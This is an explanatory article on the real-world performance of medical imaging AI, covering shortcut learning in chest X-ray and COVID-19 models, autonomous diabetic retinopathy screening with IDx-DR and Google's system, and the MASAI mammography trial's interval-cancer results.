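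A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used different makes of machine, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images later. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41% compared with 33%).

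To test whether differences in pneumonia prevalence caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.739 on new images from the two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two systems but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

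### How a marker can outweigh the lungs

A small invented example shows why training favours a shortcut. Two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. The first puts a metal marker on its images, and 80% of its patients have the disease. The second uses no marker, and 20% of its patients have the disease. At both hospitals, a shadow appears in the lungs of 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones. A model that used only the marker would therefore be right for 80% of patients, while one that used only the shadow would be right for 75%.

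| Marker | Lung shadow | Diseased / healthy in training | Model's estimate of disease | Diseased / healthy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 600 / 50 | 92% | 150 / 200 |
| Yes | No | 200 / 150 | 57% | 50 / 600 |
| No | Yes | 150 / 200 | 43% | 600 / 50 |
| No | No | 50 / 600 | 8% | 200 / 150 |

A well-trained model learns how common the disease is in each row. With an operating threshold of 50%, it flags every image with a marker and no others, whatever the lungs look like, because the marker multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and the shadow by only 3. On new images from the same hospitals, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. A model that used only the shadow would reach 75%, so a developer comparing the two would choose the one that relies on the marker.

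Now suppose another region uses the model, but there the disease rate is 20% at the hospital with markers and 80% at the hospital without them. The model's sensitivity and specificity both fall to 20%, and its ROC area falls from 0.88 to 0.28, which is much worse than guessing. The model that used only the shadow would still have a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. In practice, a correlation may only weaken or disappear at a new hospital rather than reverse, and the loss is then smaller.

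### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported that their networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned.

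The first dataset combined 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but its negative images were from one hospital and its positive images were taken later at several. Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on Spanish data and poorly on the first dataset.

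DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size was not the cause. They also considered concept shift, a change in what the label meant, because images in scientific papers tend to be clear examples, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

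The team then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, arrows that someone had added for publication, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The team also trained generative networks to make negative images look convincingly positive and positive images look convincingly negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, as well as markers and the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 models usually gave the altered images the opposite label, so they depended largely on features that the generative networks had changed.

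For more direct evidence, the researchers swapped the side markers by hand between a positive and a negative image. The odds of COVID-19 predicted by one model rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This test used a single pair of images, so it shows that a marker could dominate the model's prediction but not how often it did.

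Later studies support the view that the data were the main problem. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 on held-out images from a public collection to 0.64 on a private hospital collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Data can vary even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model's area under the curve was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, which covered a longer period.

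DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative images. That would prevent the source from predicting the label perfectly, but weaker correlations could remain. Mount Sinai and the NIH both supplied images with and without pneumonia, and the network still learned to use the source hospital as a cue.

External validation can also miss a shortcut if the cue predicts the disease at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from unfamiliar hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in men everywhere, a model could use sex to improve its score without detecting the disease. Some of the models' performance on the external test may have come from cues like this.

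### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

At almost any hospital, a model can use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out, and it is usually much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of the collapsed lung. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

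In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's ROC area was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its precision was 90% for cases with a drain and 60% for those without.

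The researchers call this problem hidden stratification, because a single label covers groups that differ in ways the test does not record. Suppose a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set have a drain, the model's overall sensitivity is 86%. In an emergency department where no patient has yet received a drain, its sensitivity would be 50%. Testing at a second hospital might not reveal this, because many patients there would have drains too.

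Even a model that doesn't rely on a misleading cue can perform worse on some types of case than its overall results suggest. A network for detecting hip fractures had an overall sensitivity of 98%, but it caught only 90% of subtle fractures, which doctors are also more likely to miss.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important groups in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss a rare group. Finally, software can sort images into clusters by the features the network has extracted. For the collapsed lungs, this produced a cluster with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the known groups.

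Drains can also make a model perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias*, a 2024 paper, found such a difference in a pneumothorax model when drains were distributed as in the original data. When the researchers balanced the drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that had noticed only the original difference might have tried to correct for sex without addressing the distribution of drains, which was the main cause.

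Software can now do some of the drain labelling that used to require a radiologist. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent built a drain detector with a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 97.1% on held-back images. Those images came from a collection that has drain labels only for patients with a collapsed lung, so the detector may be less accurate for other patients. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found that an earlier detector had missed a visible drain in three of five images they inspected.

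### Testing the remedies at new hospitals

**More varied training data** is the most obvious remedy, but pooling two collections has produced mixed results. Ong Ly and colleagues trained models to recognise several chest conditions and tested them on collections they had not used in training. MIMIC comes from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford:

| Training images | Tested on | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
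| MIMIC | NIH | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.76 |
| MIMIC and CheXpert | NIH | 0.77 |
| MIMIC | CheXpert | 0.73 |
| MIMIC and NIH | CheXpert | 0.69 |

Adding data from a second hospital helped very little in the first comparison and made results worse in the second. The combined MIMIC and NIH set had fewer than half as many images as MIMIC alone, which may explain part of the decline. These results do not rule out a benefit from using dozens of hospitals, but they show that a developer cannot assume each added source will help.

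Ong Ly and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the loss without outside images. They train a model on images whose pixels have been randomly shuffled, which destroys the anatomy but preserves the overall brightness and contrast. Any performance above guessing must come from a shortcut. The model trained on shuffled MIMIC images had an area of 0.63, or 0.13 above guessing. Subtracting 0.13 from the normal model's 0.85 gives about 0.72, close to the 0.73 it achieved on CheXpert. The method was less useful for the model trained on CheXpert because it underestimated that model's performance. It would also miss shortcuts such as a drain or a metal marker, because shuffling destroys their shapes.

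**Balanced training** removes the correlation between a known cue and the disease. In Zech's experiment, the balanced model performed about equally well at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, although the small number of cases in Indiana makes this result imprecise. *MIMM-X* (2025) found that rebalancing removed most of the information about age and sex from a model's features, but noted that developers must know about a shortcut before they can rebalance the data to remove it.

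A related method adjusts the model's output instead of its training data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes a network trained on images in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its ROC area was 0.995 on test images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and 0.23 where it did not. Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. This changed the area to 0.73 on both sets of test images. In the invented example above, the same correction would remove the marker's effect, so the score would depend only on the lung shadow and the area would be 0.75.

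This result suggests that the network had extracted useful information about the lungs, but the drain outweighed it in the network's predictions. However, the method requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain. Kina and Petersen also used only 100 test images from the same collection, so they have not shown that the gain would hold at another hospital.

**Removing demographic information** has been tested more extensively on external data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. The features of ordinary models contained information about patients' age, sex and race, and the share of sick patients these models missed differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Several corrections reduced these gaps on MIMIC with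 little loss of overall performance. One of them, adversarial training, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features and penalises the model when the prediction is correct.

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of diagnostic task and demographic trait. In five, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three others the two were only weakly related. Choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC. Of the methods they compared, adversarial training gave the smallest average gap at new hospitals. Removing demographic information therefore helps somewhat at new hospitals, but each hospital still needs to check the result on its own patients.

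Adversarial training can also target other cues. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, used it to remove information about whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and performance at an outside hospital improved. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, used a similar method to make features from two collections indistinguishable. As they increased the penalty on distinguishable features, performance on the second collection rose at first and then fell. The method cannot work if all the diseased images come from one source, because removing information about the source also removes information about the disease.

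**Large-scale pretraining** trains a network on many images before it learns to diagnose disease. Bouaziz and colleagues compared a network pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays with one pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. They trained both to diagnose disease from NIH images and tested them on CheXpert images, which came from a hospital not used in that training. When they trained only the final layer, the ROC area was 0.87 for the X-ray network and 0.82 for the photograph network. When they also adjusted some of the earlier layers, the areas were 0.88 and 0.85. The researchers had no records of repeated runs, so they could not say whether the X-ray network's advantage was larger than random variation between training runs. In separate tests on another collection, the networks' features still contained information about where in the collection an image came from.

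### Shortcuts in foundation models

Foundation models for chest X-rays learn from very large collections of images, often by matching them with radiologists' reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six of these models detected collapsed lungs without further training. The measure combined precision and sensitivity, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Five of the models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with chest drains than on those without. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in the MIMIC dataset.

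Pedersen and colleagues tested one of the same models, MedCLIP, after training a final layer on NIH images. Its ROC area was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner's team had found. This does not establish that the model ignores drains. The researchers apparently also divided the images without a collapsed lung by whether they contained a drain. If so, either all or none of the images in each group had a drain, so its presence could not help the model rank them. The automatic labels also recorded drains in 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung, which seems implausibly high.

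Kina and Petersen's comparison is clearer because they separated out the cases where the drain was misleading. Two medical foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, did better overall than the conventional network, and recalibration improved them further. Yet MedImageInsight still overestimated the chance of a collapsed lung when a drain was present and underestimated it when there was none. The underestimates are more dangerous because they affect untreated patients.

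General-purpose models that can describe an X-ray in words have similar weaknesses. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that one such model relied partly on pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can have good average accuracy but perform very poorly on particular findings. A hospital considering any of these models for its emergency department would therefore need separate results for each condition, measured on patients whose X-rays were taken before treatment.

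## Automated eye screening for diabetic retinopathy

A radiologist who reads the same X-ray as a model can catch the model's mistakes, but some systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy give patients a result without a doctor looking at the image. Researchers call these systems autonomous.

The main argument for automated screening is that many people with diabetes don't get the regular eye exams they need. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the recommended schedule. Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). An autonomous system could give people a result during an ordinary clinic visit.

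### How IDx-DR produces a result

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe four steps:

1. **Image capture.** A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.
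2. **Quality check.** Software checks that the photographs show the right area and have acceptable focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the operator can make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more.
3. **Lesion detection.** Separate detectors look for bleeding, fatty deposits and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels and the earliest visible sign of the disease.
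4. **Result.** Another program combines the detectors' outputs. The clinic receives one of two instructions, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) quotes: refer the patient to an eye care professional, or rescreen in 12 months.

The system refers patients with "more than mild" retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina. Because it detects known lesions, it should have less opportunity to use shortcuts than a network trained directly on whole images, although each detector could still learn misleading cues.

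### The trial behind the authorisation

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices in 2017. IDx, the company Abràmoff led, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor held the results and locked the software so the company could not change it while the trial ran.

The reference standard was unusually strong. After the clinic's staff had finished, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with scans of its thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's result. They could therefore find disease that did not appear in the system's photographs.

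Of the 819 participants with both a reference grade and a result from IDx-DR, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system flagged 173 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form, for a sensitivity of 87.4%. It left 556 of the other 621 unflagged, for a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, and adjusting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

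Abràmoff and colleagues report that these figures exceeded their targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The statistical test was less strict and only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. Eye doctors scored 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard in earlier studies, but they examined different patients.

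A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% on a laboratory collection, where experts graded the same photographs the system analysed. Grading rules can matter just as much. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), one version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of rules and 68% under another.

### Counting the patients who got no result

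IDx-DR can refuse to give a result if the photographs are not good enough. It did so for 33 of the 852 participants who had a reference grade, or 3.9%. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. The trial's sensitivity and specificity leave these people out, but there are other ways to count them:

| Treatment of the 33 refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
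| Count them as referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count them as failures | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Counting refusals as referrals makes sense if every refused patient then sees an eye doctor. If none do, the last row is closer to what patients experience. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, in some places lists 38 refusals instead of 33, but using 38 would barely change the table.

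Refusals matter much more when they are common and when sicker patients are more likely to be refused. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not use eye drops, because drops carry a small risk for some patients, and did not retake photographs that the system refused. Only 63% of patients got a result. Staff could not get a full set of photographs for 11%, and the system refused the photographs of another 26%.

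Patients without a result tended to be older and to have smaller pupils. Cataracts also left many patients without a result. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of photographs. Suppose 37 of every 100 patients with severe disease lack a full set, and the system detects 94% of the rest, which was its sensitivity for severe disease in this study. It would find only 59 of the 100. If all 37 then saw an eye doctor who recognised the disease, the total would rise to 96, but if only half went, it would be about 78.

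Practice also improved image quality. A medical student's photographs were unusable for 47% of patients on the first day and for none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, they were unusable for 19%.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google encountered a similar problem when it tested its retinopathy system in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Previously, nurses had emailed photographs to a specialist and typically waited one or two weeks for an answer, while Google's system could in principle answer within ten minutes.

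The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image that they believed showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

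These refusals may have prevented wrong results, but they burdened patients and clinics. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This made refusals less burdensome without lowering the quality threshold, but it required specialists, who were already scarce.

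### Later results in Thailand and India

The accuracy study that ran alongside this fieldwork had better results. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a safety measure. Specificity was about 95% for both. Because of those checks, the study could not show what would have happened to patients if the system had worked alone. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the study did not show that faster results led more patients to attend follow-up appointments, or that specialists would have time to treat them.

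*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Google's system, which had by then screened more than 600,000 people in India. The researchers, many of them from Google and its partners, sampled images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites, and three American eye doctors graded each image. Among images of adequate quality, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or more advanced retinopathy. It graded four such cases as moderate, but patients with moderate disease were also referred, so the system would not have sent home any of the patients the audit found to have severe disease. Because there were 146 severe cases, this result is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. The audit also left out images on which the three doctors could not agree, which probably removed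 some of the hardest cases.

The miss rate was low partly because it left out the cases the system did not grade. Four misses and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that the system graded only about 133 of the 146 severe cases. The clinics still referred the remaining patients, as they did everyone with an unreadable image. If the ungraded cases counted as misses, sensitivity would be about 88%.

The drawback was a large number of extra referrals. The system rejected 20.9% of the images, while the doctors considered 13.1% unreadable. Its 947 rejections were more than six times the number of severe cases. It rejected a third of images from people over 60 and 15% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues say that clinics could reduce referrals by adjusting the quality threshold, but the system would then have to grade worse images.

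Good results for Google's system do not show that competing systems work as well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several systems in India and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. Retinal Physician describes a London comparison of eight systems approved in Europe. Each found at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, but they flagged anywhere from 4.3% to 61.4% of people without visible retinopathy. In the English studies, people graded every flagged case and checked some of the unflagged ones. The software worked alone on the rest, which were most of the patients it cleared.

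### When a system should refuse

A quality check looks for problems such as blur and darkness. A system can also refuse when the photograph is clear but the diagnosis is uncertain. A simple method is to give an answer only if the model's highest probability for any diagnosis reaches a threshold. Researchers then measure two quantities:

- Coverage = images answered / all images
- Error rate = wrong answers / images answered

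Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it also lowers the error rate if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared several ways of measuring uncertainty for three eye diseases and found that refusing uncertain cases helped substantially with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ramalingam, Riaz and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off between caution and coverage for retinopathy.

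A distribution shift can change a model's scores so much that a threshold chosen on one collection of images fails on another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) describes a research system trained to recognise eight eye conditions and healthy eyes in a collection of photographs from Bangladesh. All its thresholds were set on images from that collection. Its specificity for glaucoma was 93% on other images from the collection but 41% on photographs from a new camera, where it labelled most of the normal eyes as having glaucoma. That threshold decided which eyes to flag, but a threshold for refusing to classify an image also depends on the model's scores. A clinic with a new camera should therefore test a refusal threshold chosen elsewhere before relying on it.

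Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar images before diagnosis. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that software can reliably separate retinal photographs from other images if trained on varied examples. This would stop a clinic from accidentally getting a diagnosis for a photograph of something else, but a retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera would still pass. IDx-DR's maker reduced this risk by supporting only one camera model in the United States.

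### Limits on use and responsibility for errors

The camera restriction is one of the limits the FDA placed on IDx-DR's intended use. The 2018 authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the system reports only whether they have more than mild retinopathy. Clinics must retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Patients also need separate checks for other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result for retinopathy.

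These limits make mistakes less harmful. A false positive leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have anyway. The FDA considered misses more serious but noted that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings offer another chance to find it. However, a patient whose retina has not changed would probably get the same wrong result the next year. In a separate test of IDx-DR, 23 of 24 people got the same result from all ten sets of photographs. A system that misses 13% of cases would miss fewer than 2% twice if its misses were independent, but this test suggests they are not. Repeat screening helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see, and only if the patient returns.

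The law on who is responsible for a wrong result is unsettled. When AI only advises a doctor, most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). For autonomous systems, where no doctor reads the image, Abràmoff and others have argued that the maker should be liable if the clinic uses the system properly and within its approved use, and that the clinic should be responsible for doing so, according to *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*. The American Medical Association also recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use* (2023).

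IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes as exceptional. Abràmoff proposed that the company be responsible for a missed case if the patient was eligible and the clinic had photographed them correctly, and that the clinic be responsible for using an unapproved camera or sending a patient home after a refusal.

No one can be held responsible for an error until someone discovers it. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists one adverse-event report for this type of device, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. A single report is weak evidence of safety, because a patient with a false negative may not notice loss of sight for years and no doctor has seen the photographs. Random audits like the one in India can find such errors much sooner.

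## AI in breast screening and the readers who work with it

In breast screening, unlike autonomous eye screening, software usually assists radiologists, who still decide which women need further tests. Radiologists who rely too much on the software may miss the cancers it misses.

### Double reading and interval cancers

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree or find a case difficult, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what the second reading added in 99,013 examinations. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second radiologists, who did not know the first result, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. Each extra cancer took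 about 1,200 extra readings and came with six or seven false alarms. Many countries have too few radiologists to sustain double reading easily.

Even when two radiologists read the same mammogram, they miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, while others were already visible on it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews that found highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in about 20% to 30% of interval cancers.

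The interval cancer rate is also a better measure of success than the number of cancers found. A programme can find more cancers by detecting slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. Finding these does not reduce the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

### How the MASAI trial used a risk score

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with the AI software Transpara. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

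In the AI group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to look at the images without the marks first. They were also told to recall women whose examinations were in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

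Lång and colleagues reported how many cancers radiologists found at each score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Second readings are most useful where cancer is most common. However, the table includes only cancers that the radiologists found, so it can't show how many they missed in women with low scores. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Most of the cancers hardest to find at screening would therefore get one reading instead of two.

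The developers had set the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. A programme that adopts this method cannot assume that the share of women who get a second reading will match the developer's figure.

### The final results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reported the main result after two years of follow-up. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. The table combines results from both papers. Its numbers of interval cancers are the published rates multiplied by the size of each group.

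| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

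Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. This would save about 970 hours at the rate Lång and colleagues assumed, 50 examinations an hour. They did not measure the actual reading time, and a radiologist reading alone may spend longer on each examination.

### Were there really 12% fewer interval cancers?

News reports emphasised a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and a Barcelona radiologist told Science Media Centre Spain (2026, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*) that the improvement was clinically relevant. The reduction amounts to 11 cancers, or about one for every 4,700 women screened with AI. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. With counts this low, the uncertainty is simple to estimate:

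- Ratio of the two rates = (82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88
- Standard error of the ratio's logarithm ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15
- 95% confidence interval = 0.88 × e^(±1.96 × 0.15) = 0.65 to 1.18

This matches the published interval. The data are compatible with between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. The AI group would have had about 93 interval cancers at the other group's rate, and the confidence interval runs from 61 to 110. The *p*-value was 0.41, so a difference at least this large would appear about 41% of the time if AI made no difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

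MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing possible harm against the saving in work. AI would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%.

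Choosing the margin, like choosing an operating threshold, is partly a judgement about values. An increase of 20% would mean about 19 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group, or one for every 2,800 women. A programme with enough radiologists might not accept that risk, but others might accept it to cut readings by 44%, especially if a shortage of radiologists would otherwise delay screening.

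The trial provides good evidence that using AI in this way does not increase interval cancers by more than a fifth, but it does not establish that AI reduces them. The researchers said the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). By a standard formula, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

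The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers, with 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, and 38 cancers over 2 cm across or more advanced compared with 48. These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues did not formally test them.

### What the extra cancers mean

The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031) and consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Hall reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it.

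However, sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers do not fall. With 338 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening.

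Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. Chance could explain some of this difference but probably not all of it. Standard screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next round, and others may never have caused harm.

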